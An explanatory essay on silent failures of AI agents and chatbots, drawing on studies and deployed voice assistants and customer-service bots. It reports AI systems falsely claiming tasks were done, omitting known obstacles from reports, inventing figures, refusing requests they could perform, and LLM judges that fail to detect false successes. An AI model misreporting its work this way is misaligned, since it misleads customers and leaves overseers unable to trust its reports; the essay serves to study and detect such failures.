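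The questions in recall tests also all have answers, whereas customers sometimes ask about an account that doesn't exist, leave out a detail that changes the answer or assume something false. The right response may be to ask whether the father's account is in joint names, but a test that grades only short answers gives no credit for that. Recall tests also don't require the model to do anything, so they can't detect an assistant that says a payment was changed when the bank's records show it wasn't.

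## When an agent fails plausibly, who notices?

Suppose the bank gives its assistant a payments tool. The assistant tells the customer, "I've moved the allotment payment to your account," but the bank's records still show the standing order on her father's account. The assistant or the bank's monitoring software might catch the mistake. Otherwise it stays hidden until somebody notices the missing money.

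### Faults with and without an error message

An agent's only information about what happened in the bank's systems comes from its tools, and tools can fail too. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested how often agents notice. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking, share trading and a file system. In most runs, a tool failed once, early on. Some of these failures produced an error message because the tool had timed out, been removed or had an input renamed. In the others, the tool returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. Another model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

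| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% | 88.3% to 94.1% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 45.7% to 71.2% |
| A correct result | 26.8% | 17.8% to 36.5% |

The last row shows that agents often report problems when nothing is wrong, so some of the 58.8% would have raised a concern anyway. If these false alarms occur independently of real faults, the share of faults that agents actually noticed is

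$$d = \frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

where *r* is the rate of reported problems after a fault and *b* is the rate after a correct result. This gives about 88% for error messages and 44% for wrong values. On this rough estimate, the agents missed more than half of the wrong values.

Agents detected each of the three kinds of error message about 91% of the time, although each kind calls for a different response. They were apparently reacting to the message itself. A records system that returned last month's balance would produce no such message.

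Asking the agent to check each tool result did not help in a test on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, where detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Models that reason before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family, most clearly for Qwen3. The reasoning models changed their plans more often but recovered no better. All six models are well behind today's best models, which may notice more faults. The method also didn't count cases where an agent noticed a problem but didn't mention it.

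Wrong values rarely changed what the agents did. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched each other about as often (63.3%). But an agent can still repeat a wrong value it has only read, so it could tell a customer the wrong balance even though the bank's records are all correct.

### Searches that come back empty

Tools can also return nothing when they process a request incorrectly. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people, while the same search with "vice_president" found none. The service reported success both times. An agent that receives the second response can't tell whether no such people exist or the service doesn't support the term.

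Li and colleagues gave 12 models tasks in everyday English and let them search live services. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The model tried a different value in only 11 of those (12%) and never found the missing records. One model tried "information security", then "security", then "infosec", none of which the service accepted. Another removed the filter and got 42.6 million records.

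In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that no matching records existed. In 12% it made up a figure, in one case an estimate of "5 to 7 million" engineers. Most replies included some hedging, but a hedge still leaves the user to notice the failure, and the user has less information than the agent. The researchers counted a fault as detected only if the model retried, so they may have missed cases where it recognized a possible fault but didn't retry. They also chose terms that the services were likely to reject, so these figures show what happens after a misunderstanding but not how often misunderstandings occur.

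The bank could have the same problem. If its payments system files allotment rent under "ground rent", a search for "allotment" might return nothing, and the assistant might tell the customer that her father had no such payment.

Li and colleagues tested a remedy that lists the accepted values in the tool's machine-readable description, so that software can check each request. The original description of one search field gave a single example from at least 18 accepted values. With this description, the 12 models chose an unaccepted value in all 88 attempts. With the full list, they did so in none of 89.

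The researchers also sent deliberately faulty requests to services from 27 vendors. When the description contained a rule that software could check, all 111 faulty requests that the service did not correctly interpret produced an error. When the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, whose platform checked the requests, but the mechanism is simple. The check turns a fault that agents usually miss into an error message that they usually notice.

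Closed lists also stopped a less obvious failure. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models had searched for "used" in all 23 attempts, because the documentation mentioned only "used" and "new", even though the service had a code for certified pre-owned cars. Users got a list of real cars of the wrong kind, with no sign that anything had failed.

Few services provide rules that software can use to check inputs. In 2,501 public descriptions of programming interfaces, only 15.2% of inputs had any such rule. A bank that builds its own tools can add these rules, but they won't catch a wrong value in the correct format.

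### Agents that notice and carry on

An agent can also know about a problem and leave it out of its report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles, though they performed about as well on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior under "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the increase appeared in two tests, and a typical obstacle was a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions.

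In these cases the agent could see the fault, but its report hid it from the user. The models are among the most capable available, so greater capability evidently doesn't guarantee a candid report. How often they would leave obstacles out of their reports in customer service is unknown.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied what agents do when software flags a result as suspect. Their agents had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions. In the runs with a fault, the catalogue's interface ran a different query from the one the agent had sent, for instance by ignoring a condition, but still reported success.

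The researchers' software tests each count with extra queries. Suppose the father's account has 12 standing orders and the assistant asks how many are for rent. The number for rent plus the number not for rent has to equal 12. If the system ignores the word "rent", it returns 12 for the first number, and the total is too high. In general, for any conditions *A* and *B*,

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

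where *N* is the number of matching records. The software can therefore find a fault without knowing the right answer. Dip and colleagues compared several ways of using this check on seven open models:

| What happened after a failed check | Wrong answers in runs with a fault | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| The agent received a warning | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
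| The agent received a warning and could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| The software withheld the number | 1.7% | 0% to 3.7% |

The warning alone made little difference, although the agents noticed it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in runs without a fault to 0.43 after a warning, and in 40% of the wrong answers they mentioned the warning but still gave the number.

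Permission to abstain made little difference without the check, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong. This complicates Anthropic's advice to give a model explicit permission to say "I don't know". For faults like these, where nothing in the response looks wrong, permission seems to help only when the model also gets a signal that it doesn't know.

Instructions also worked much better on some models than others. With both a warning and permission to abstain, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer in 2.3% of runs with a fault, but the related models Terra and Luna did so in 35.9% and 45.1%. When the software withheld the number, none of the three gave a wrong answer more than 1.4% of the time. A bank that changes models every few months would probably do better to enforce the check in software than to rely on a prompt.

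The software prevented wrong answers mostly by making the agent abstain, which turned silent failures into visible ones. When it withheld suspect numbers from the seven open models, they gave no count in 95.8% of runs with a fault, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. In runs without a fault, their accuracy stayed at 84.9%.

It also misses some errors. Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after designing the software. When they tested the software on these without a model, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some faults kept the sums consistent. An alternative version that tried to repair wrong counts returned 49 wrong numbers marked as verified. Checking sums also can't test the answer to a question like "Will you keep paying the rent?"

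### Can software recognise a false success?

If the agent says it has moved the payment when it hasn't, the bank's next chance to find out is a monitor that reads the conversation. A false success is an agent's claim that it completed a task when the records show otherwise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how common false successes are and how well software can find them.

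The main data are 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a test related to τ-Banking. Eight families of models acted as agents for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, and a language model played the customer. After each conversation, a program compared the company's final records with the correct ones. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations.

Advani then used a set of word patterns to sort the failures by the agent's last message. In a false success, the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund. In an honest failure, it admitted that it couldn't do the task, handed over to a person or asked whether to proceed. Messages that fitted both descriptions or neither were classed as ambiguous. Human labels agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of 200 cases.

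| | Conversations | Failures | False successes, share of failures | Honest failures, share of failures | False successes, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | about 0.4% |

In about one in ten of the airline and retail test conversations, the agent therefore wrongly told the customer that the job was done. These false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In those cases, Qwen3-Max-Thinking gave reasons why the action should have worked, then reported that it had, without checking the records.

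Companies often monitor agents with a "judge", a second language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani compared five judges with much simpler text classifiers. The measure was AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If a monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score *s*, and *F* and *T* are a randomly chosen false success and a randomly chosen true success, then

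$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_F > s_T) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_F = s_T)$$

The score is the chance that the monitor rates the false success as more suspicious than the true one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

The highest judge score under any prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's last message. With the whole transcript, it scored 0.58. Adding the actions the agent should have taken raised its score only to 0.63. Text classifiers that counted words and word pairs, trained on conversations with known outcomes, scored about 0.83 on tasks not in their training data.

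The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. False successes and honest failures are both failures, so an accurate judge should recognise both. Instead, the judges' failure scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for conversations with confident closing language than for those in which the agent admitted a problem. When an agent said "I'm unable to process this refund", the judge could identify the failure from that statement alone. The classifiers had learned from the outcomes to treat phrases such as "has been" and "successfully" as possible signs of failure.

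Advani had used similar phrases to define a false success, so the classifiers might just have learned that definition. But removing the 30 most informative features lowered one classifier's score only from 0.940 to 0.939, in a test where the same tasks could appear in both the training and test data. A classifier that used the whole conversation scored 0.932, and leaving out the last message lowered that only to 0.924, so the rest of the conversation must also contain useful signs.

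A second test, AppWorld, supports the finding that false success is common. Coding agents used simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded success. The models were older, and Advani left out two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished.

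AppWorld is much weaker evidence about monitors because every run used to compare the judges with a classifier had failed. The judges scored at most 0.54 and the classifier 0.95, but a perfect judge would have called every run a failure and scored 0.5. The classifier had to separate false claims of success from admitted failures, which an operator could do by reading what the agent recorded. The comparison didn't test an operator's real difficulty, which is separating false claims of success from true ones.

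### How much a reviewer would catch

A company could use the classifier to choose conversations for staff to read. On the customer-service data, flagging the most suspicious 10% caught 72% of false successes, and half of the flags were false alarms. Suppose 70 of 1,000 apparently successful conversations are false successes. Staff who read the 100 flagged conversations would find about 50 of the 70, compared with about seven if they read 100 picked at random.

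Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% at the same flag rate, but the two figures are not comparable. If *f* is the share of conversations flagged, *P* the share of flags that are correct and *R* the share of false successes caught, the share of false successes in the whole test set must be

$$\pi = \frac{fP}{R}$$

This puts false successes at about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged only a tenth of the conversations in its set could have caught at most about 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are. The classifier still scores much higher, though all five judges are older models and current ones may do better.

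The classifier also needs examples from the company that uses it. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the simplest version's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. A classifier trained on agents from 2024 scored 0.73 on newer ones, so a bank would need to label more conversations after changing its model.

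### Why telecom was different

In the airline and retail tests, only the agent could change the company's records. In the telecom test, the simulated customer could also use tools and check the situation independently. Advani suggests that this check discouraged false claims. If an agent says it has fixed a phone and the customer replies that the phone still doesn't work, the conversation can continue until the agent fixes it or admits that it can't.

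The explanation is plausible but untested. There was only one such setting, with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways. Running the same tasks with and without the customer's tools could test it.

A bank could try the idea cheaply. After a change to a payment, the chat window could show the current standing order directly from the bank's records, bypassing the language model. A customer who saw her father's account number there would know that the payment hadn't moved.

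The bank can also compare the agent's claim with its records automatically. Unlike a benchmark, the bank usually doesn't know the correct final state for each task. But if the agent says it changed a standing order, for example, the bank can check whether any standing order changed during the conversation. In AppWorld, false successes often followed a long series of lookups that changed nothing, which such a check would catch.

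Checking the agent's claim against the records would not catch a change to the wrong payment, or one that the customer had no authority to request, because the claim and the records would agree. It would also miss a wrong balance or wrong advice about the bank's rules, since neither changes the records. Advani concludes that high-stakes uses probably need direct checks against the records, with text classifiers used to choose what people review.

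### When a person finally notices

Wu recorded how long failures stayed hidden in the personal assistant whose automated checks had prevented none of 15 incidents in advance. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting news and writing a daily digest, and sends the results to its owner over messaging apps. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which it was failing while its automated indicators showed no problem. A person reading the output eventually found about 70% of them. The failures had lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

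In one incident, a malformed character in text from the web caused a request to a language model to fail. A programming mistake then saved the error messages where the day's findings should have gone. Another model, which was supposed to summarise the findings, was given the error messages instead and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). Each part of the system had passed its result to the next as usual, and the owner received the analysis as an ordinary report.

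In another incident, the assistant's model took a list of research papers as input and generated an announcement of a software release that had never happened. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into a believable story. An intent classifier can also run the wrong script after an error, but it can't generate a false explanation.

The failures that stayed hidden longest were not the most fluent. In the 60-day incident, a backup failed because the operating system blocked access to a disk. It also blocked some of the tools Wu used to investigate, and those tools returned empty results that looked normal. In the 13-hour incident, the assistant's replies to the user came out blank. Even a complete absence of replies can last for hours if the system relies on a person to notice it.

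Wu's monitoring also failed silently. For months, 67 automated checks ran no code and reported that everything was fine. Wu discovered the problem after introducing a fault to test a new check and seeing no alarm. A bank could test its monitors the same way, by giving them conversations that contain a known false success.

These figures come from one system, and its owner and operator did the study with help from an AI model. Nobody independent classified the incidents. The count leaves out failures that are still hidden and those that the tests caught immediately, which affects both the 70% and the durations. The study still shows that thousands of automated tests can pass while a person reading the output sees that something is wrong.

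Wu was also unusually well placed to notice failures, as an owner who received the same digest every day, knew roughly what it should contain, and reserved half an hour a week to look for problems. A bank's customer may ask about a bereavement once in a decade, and so has little to compare the answer with. Even people whose task was to judge answers often accepted wrong ones as correct in Zhou and colleagues' study.

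Whether the customer notices a false success depends largely on when the consequences arrive. The customer who hears that the allotment payment has moved will probably believe it until the next payment date, which for an annual rent could be months away. If the bank then closes her father's account and the payment stops, the council's allotment officer may be the first to notice. Wrong advice can go unnoticed even longer, because a customer who is wrongly told that the bank can't continue the rent payments may simply pay the rent herself.

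### Measures that improve as failures disappear from view

Many companies judge their chatbots by how often they fall back and by containment, the share of conversations that never reach staff. Neither measure requires anyone to know whether the customer got what they wanted. If *G* is the number of requests that the chatbot handles correctly without staff, *S* the number of silent failures and *N* the total, and every visible failure leads to a handoff, then

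$$\text{containment} = \frac{G+S}{N}$$

An extra silent failure raises containment by exactly as much as an extra customer served.

Advani's results show how large the effect could be. Suppose two agents each fail in 175 of 1,000 conversations, close to the overall failure rate in the customer-service tests. One makes false claims of success in 13% of its failures, as GPT-5.2 did, and the other in 79%, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking did. If each hands all its other failures to staff, and does not hand over any other conversations, the results are:

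| Per 1,000 conversations | 13% of failures are false successes | 79% of failures are false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 825 | 825 |
| Handed to staff | 152 | 37 |
| False successes | 23 | 138 |
| Containment | 85% | 96% |

The two agents complete the same number of tasks, but the second makes six times as many false claims and scores much better on containment. A company that used containment to choose between models or prompts would choose the second. That agent would also appear to cost less, at least until the 138 customers started to call back.

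The fallback rate has a similar flaw. When a generated answer replaces the fallback, as it can in Copilot Studio, the recorded rate drops whether the answer is right or wrong. Error dashboards don't reveal the wrong answers, because they count the error messages that agents already tend to notice. A satisfaction survey at the end of the chat may not reveal them either, since the customer has just heard that everything is done.

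Both measures also penalise correct handoffs, so removing an agent's permission to abstain would appear on the dashboard as an improvement. A team with a containment target therefore has a reason to remove it, even though that permission helped a great deal in Dip and colleagues' experiment.

A fall in fallbacks can reflect better service. The invented bank's new bot had 94% fewer visible failures on rare requests and did serve more customers. But a bot that had learned only to claim success would produce the same fall, so the bank would have to check outcomes to tell the two apart. Repeat contact about the same payment within a few weeks would be one sign of failure, if the bank links the two conversations. That check would still miss customers who believe the payment has moved and have no reason to call.

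## What does the record from deployed systems show?

Companies rarely publish how often their chatbots get things right, so the public record is mostly reviews, usage figures and individual complaints. Voice assistants come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because many people have now made the same requests to an older assistant and its replacement, often through the same speaker. Amazon started to replace Alexa with Alexa+, which runs on large language models, in March 2025 and opened it to all US customers in February 2026. Google began moving owners of its smart speakers from Google Assistant to Gemini for Home in autumn 2025.

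### Voice assistants before and after

Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, calls the older voice assistants "template matchers" in *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, The Verge, 2025). He says they listened for a keyword and then for one to three more words, such as a station after "play radio". A language model accepts many more phrasings, so it has more ways to misunderstand a request. Its output also varies between attempts, and it has to write a correctly formed instruction for the software that controls the device. Riedl thinks all of this adds errors. His explanation is plausible, but neither Amazon nor Google has published data that would test it.

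Reviewers mostly agree that the new assistants are better at complex or loosely worded requests. When Tuohy said "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", Alexa+ adjusted the lights and the thermostat. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*, the old Alexa often answered a five-year-old's questions with "I'm not sure how to help you with that", while Alexa+ understood almost every request despite the child's pauses and repeated words. It also turned on the extractor fan when the reviewer said the bathroom was damp. In *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025), Kevin Roose of The New York Times reports setting three kitchen timers with one sentence.

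Gemini for Home had similar successes. When Tuohy said she was cooking and didn't want to get too hot, it turned down the air conditioning (*Google built a great smart speaker, but Gemini isn’t ready for it*, 2026). Gizmodo found that multi-step commands mostly worked. An early tester at Android Authority called Gemini a massive upgrade on Google Assistant, which had often answered longer commands with "Sorry, I don't understand".

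These successes fit the claim that pretraining helps with rare requests, but most of them involve common requests in unusual words. For example, turning on a fan is a common command, even if few people ask for it by complaining about damp. In controlled tests, pretraining also had its clearest advantage with unusual wording. The reviews contain much less evidence about requests that are rare in substance, such as those that depend on an exception in a single company's rules.

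Meanwhile, Alexa+ handled some of the most common commands worse than its predecessor. Roose found it "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks", as 9to5Mac reported, and it ignored his requests to cancel an alarm. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), Martin Thalberg wrote that he named a lamp and a brightness, and Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. He went back to the old Alexa after a week and wrote that he preferred "I don't know how to help you with that" to a system that misunderstood simple commands.

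### Refusing to turn on the lights

Many of these failures were visible. Alexa+ repeatedly told Tuohy it couldn't run her coffee machine's routine, and gave a different excuse almost every time. Gemini sometimes told her a programme wasn't available when it was. In the middle of a recipe, it wouldn't tell her when to add the tomatoes until it had verified her voice.

Google has confirmed that this happened more widely. It wrote on 27 May in its release notes, *What's new in Google Home* (Google, 2026), that Gemini was now less likely to turn down requests it could carry out, including ones for music and lights.

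Neither side of the debate predicts this. If language models mainly improve the handling of rare requests, they should still handle common ones at least as well as older chatbots did. If they mainly hide their failures, they shouldn't refuse to turn on a light that they can control. The controlled tests contained hints of this pattern. Claude scored below even a word-count baseline on the flight questions in ATIS, and on CLINC150 it wrongly rejected far more in-scope messages than RoBERTa did.

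Users can easily notice mistaken refusals, but a company may have trouble counting them. A language model's reply of "I can't do that" may be correct or mistaken, and the company can't tell which without checking what the device can do.

### Saying it and not doing it

The new assistants also reported success when nothing had happened. Gemini said it was turning on Tuohy's living-room television and launching ESPN, then did neither. Alexa+ told a reviewer for Fortune in July 2025 that Spotify was playing when it wasn't.

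The technology reviewer David Pogue tried 135 tasks with Alexa+ in summer 2026 for *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, and it got about half of them right. When he asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five", it played the wrong track. When he complained, it said it had found "the real deal" and played another wrong one. Pogue spent hours troubleshooting before he discovered that Alexa+ had registered his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for individual songs. An error message that named the account type would have spared him that work.

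Pogue's 50% is a poor estimate of how often Alexa+ fails in ordinary use. He took many tasks from Amazon's own list of more than 50 things to try, which presumably favours new features over everyday commands. A single wrong account setting could also make every song request fail. He didn't count refusals and false successes separately. Amazon told him his account did "not reflect the experience most customers are having" and that it had begun to fix several of the bugs.

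When a home assistant falsely claims to have completed a request, people usually find out within seconds, because they can see the television or hear that nothing is playing. In the telecom conversations in Advani's study, the simulated customer could also check the phone, and agents rarely made false claims. But Alexa+ made such claims to Pogue despite the immediate feedback, so feedback may do more to expose false claims than to prevent them.

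Wrong information is harder to notice. In Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?* (June 2026), Bernhard Rotter describes asking Alexa+ how deep Lake Neufeld in Austria is. It said only a few metres, but the lake is 24 metres deep. Rotter caught the error only because he knew people dive there. When he asked the Alexa app the same question to get a screenshot, it answered correctly every time, so someone testing the question there would have missed the error. He still considered the upgrade a massive leap forward.

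A wrong action can also go unnoticed if the user doesn't see its result until later. Briefly's *Google says its confusing Gemini Home rollout is going just great* quotes an example from Google's list of frequently asked questions, in which a user asked for an alarm at 5pm and Gemini set it for the wrong time. A user might discover this error only when the alarm doesn't ring at 5pm.

### How good was the old assistant?

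Reviewers disagree about how reliable the old assistants were. Tuohy writes that the old Alexa and Google Assistant would generally turn on the lights if the user named them precisely. But the Consumer Reports reviewer had found the old Alexa increasingly buggy and had started moving his home to other systems about two years before he tried Alexa+. According to Android Central's *I upgraded to the new Google Home Speaker for the AI*, Google's new speaker obeys commands, unlike the Assistant-powered speakers of the past few years. If the old assistants got worse before the companies replaced them, the new ones will look too good when compared with the old ones' last year, and too bad when compared with people's memories of their best years.

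The new assistants are also changing quickly. By summer 2026, Alexa+, which Tuohy remembered as painfully slow, needed less than three seconds for a request that involved two rooms and a thermostat. Gemini took ten seconds. On 12 November, Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, still described lights and timers as "recurring headaches" for Google's customers. Less than two weeks later, Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, reported that Reddit users who had put off the change were pleasantly surprised by how fast Gemini turned lights on and off. Some of the failures on common requests may therefore have come from a hurried launch and be fixable, though praise from a Reddit thread is weak evidence that engineers have fixed them.

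Google's fixes are consistent with that. Its release notes for 2026 list repairs to recurring alarms, mix-ups between AM and PM, wrong artists and routines that didn't start. These faults affect common requests, so many users would have noticed and complained. Faults that affect only rare requests will draw fewer complaints and probably go unrepaired for longer.

### What Amazon and Google have published

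Neither company has published an error rate for its new assistant, either overall or separately for common and rare requests. Amazon (2026) says that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the old Alexa. Perez (2026) reports in *Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, is now available to everyone in the U.S.* that music streams rose by 25% after customers upgraded. A low single-digit percentage of customers went back to the old version.

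The number of interactions is ambiguous, because people repeat requests that fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the user keeps trying until one works, the average number of attempts is

$$\frac{1}{p}$$

If users repeat each failed request until it works, an assistant whose success rate fell from 95% to 50% would receive about 1.9 times as many requests for the same number of completed tasks. Pogue told Alexa+ four times that he wanted to use Grubhub to order his dinner. Retries probably explain only a small part of Amazon's increase, since people also use Alexa+ for long conversations that the old Alexa couldn't hold. But the figure doesn't separate new requests from repeated ones.

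The low opt-out rate is better evidence that most customers find Alexa+ acceptable. It provides little information about errors they haven't noticed. Some dissatisfied customers may also use the speaker less instead of switching back, or not know that they can switch.

Google's figures are mainly about speed. According to Android Central's *Hop to it*, Anish Kattukaran, the head of product for Google Home, said that an update had cut delays for the most common commands by 30% to 40%. He also said that error rates had fallen "significantly across the board", but gave no number. In May 2026 Google added thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to its smart displays, which will help it find failures that users recognise.

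In May 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most multi-step AI agents were 30% to 60% accurate, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals* (2025). He was describing the industry's agents in general, so the figure does not measure Alexa+'s accuracy.

### "Resolved" in customer service

Customer-service vendors publish more numbers, but most of these are counts of conversations that ended, whether or not the answer was right. One vendor, Intercom, is a useful case because it has sold both kinds of bot. Its Resolution Bot matched customers' questions to answers that a company's staff had written. In 2023 Intercom introduced Fin, which uses language models to write answers from the company's documents.

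Intercom advertised that Resolution Bot resolved about a third of common questions, and by 2025 it reported an average resolution rate of about two thirds for Fin. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved by Fin if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A conversation in which Fin gives a confident wrong answer therefore counts as resolved if the customer believes the answer or gives up.

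Suppose, for the sake of argument, that both figures covered the same 100 conversations and that 10% of each bot's "resolved" conversations ended with a wrong answer:

| Per 100 conversations | Resolution Bot | Fin |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as resolved | 33 | 67 |
| Correct answers | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong answers counted as resolved | 3 | 7 |

Fin would then give twice as many correct answers and about twice as many wrong ones. Even if Resolution Bot had never been wrong, about half of Fin's resolutions would have to be false before Fin helped fewer customers than Resolution Bot did. The increase is fairly good evidence that Fin serves more people, but silent failures could have either risen or fallen. The two figures also have different denominators. Resolution Bot's figure covers only "common questions" and leaves out the rare ones, where it would have done worst, so the real improvement on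 all questions may be larger than the figures suggest.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Repeat enquiries are a harder measure to inflate, but they don't include customers who believed a wrong answer and so didn't ask again. Klarna also compared the assistant with its human staff, not with an earlier bot.

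Klarna later changed its view of the results. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again. It did not publish the errors behind that judgement.

| Published figure | Effect of a wrong answer that the customer believes |
|---|---|
| Amazon: interactions with Alexa+ | Counts as an interaction |
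| Amazon: customers who switched back | None |
| Google: response time | None |
| Intercom: resolution rate | Counts as a success |
| Klarna: repeat enquiries | None, unless the customer finds out later |

No company appears to have published error rates broken down by how common the request is, for either an older chatbot or the language model that replaced it. Such figures would be expensive to produce because someone would have to check a sample of rare conversations by hand, and companies have little commercial reason to release them.

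### How silent failures came to light

The best-known case, like the request about the dead father's allotment, involves a bereavement. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline did not in fact allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule.

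The error surfaced when Air Canada refused the refund. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

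The chatbot in this case may well have been an older system with scripted answers. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the decision contains no description of how the chatbot worked. If it was an older system, the case is evidence that older chatbots failed silently too, although commentators often cite it as a warning about language models.

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a coding tool, found that the software logged them out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an AI-generated reply, signed "Sam", saying that a subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where other customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then said that the support bot had given a wrong answer and that the company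 was investigating a fault in its login system.

Cursor's error was discovered quickly because many customers had the same problem and could compare their experiences. A customer with a rare request has nobody to compare with. If a bank's assistant invented a rule about allotment rent, the customer who asked might be the only person who had heard of it.

In 2026, Alexa+ deleted a timer that Rotter had set while cooking. After it confirmed the timer, he went on talking to his parents. A few minutes later the device said something that nobody caught, and he later found that the timer was gone. He thinks Alexa+ mistook part of the conversation for a command. The incident is public only because Rotter reviews technology. Amazon's log might show it as a successful request to cancel a timer.

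An assistant can do what a user asks and also do something the user doesn't notice. Business Insider's *Alexa 'killed my fish'* describes a complaint from an Amazon engineer who was testing unreleased features. In October 2025, the engineer asked Alexa+ to turn off a light. It turned off the whole power strip, including an aquarium filter, and the engineer's fish died. Amazon replied that the test version differed from the public one and did not reflect customers' usual experience.

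### Why these cases give no rate

These cases prove that silent failures happen, but the number of known cases depends on much more than the number of failures. If *S* is the number of silent failures, *d* the share that somebody eventually notices and *r* the share of those that reach the public, the expected number of known cases is

$$K = S\,d\,r$$

Ten known cases could come from 1,000 silent failures if people noticed a tenth of them and publicised a tenth of those, or from ten million if both rates were one in 1,000. The press also prefers cases that are funny, expensive or embarrassing to a large company. Wu's record of 22 incidents has a similar limit.

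Complaint statistics also miss hidden failures, and they can fall even when service gets worse. Customers may complain when a bot keeps saying "I don't understand", but they have no reason to complain about a wrong answer they believe. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes complaints from bank customers who were stuck in loops and couldn't reach a person, and from some who had received inaccurate information. If a bank replaced such a bot with one that always gave a plausible answer, complaints about loops would fall, whether or not the answers were right.

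Complaints are useful for finding faults. ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* (2026) reports that customers complained about alarms, automations and device controls, which are among the features Google has been fixing. But complaints can't show whether Gemini fails on 1% of alarms or 10%, because nobody outside Google knows how many alarms people set.

### Do the companies themselves know?

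Companies that run agents could check far more than they publish. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build or run AI agents, along with 20 detailed case studies. It found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents' work, and that in 68% of cases an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Many agents then in use therefore worked under fairly close supervision, which would catch some silent failures. A customer-service bot that answers thousands of people directly is harder to supervise this way, because the customer receives the reply before any staff member sees it.

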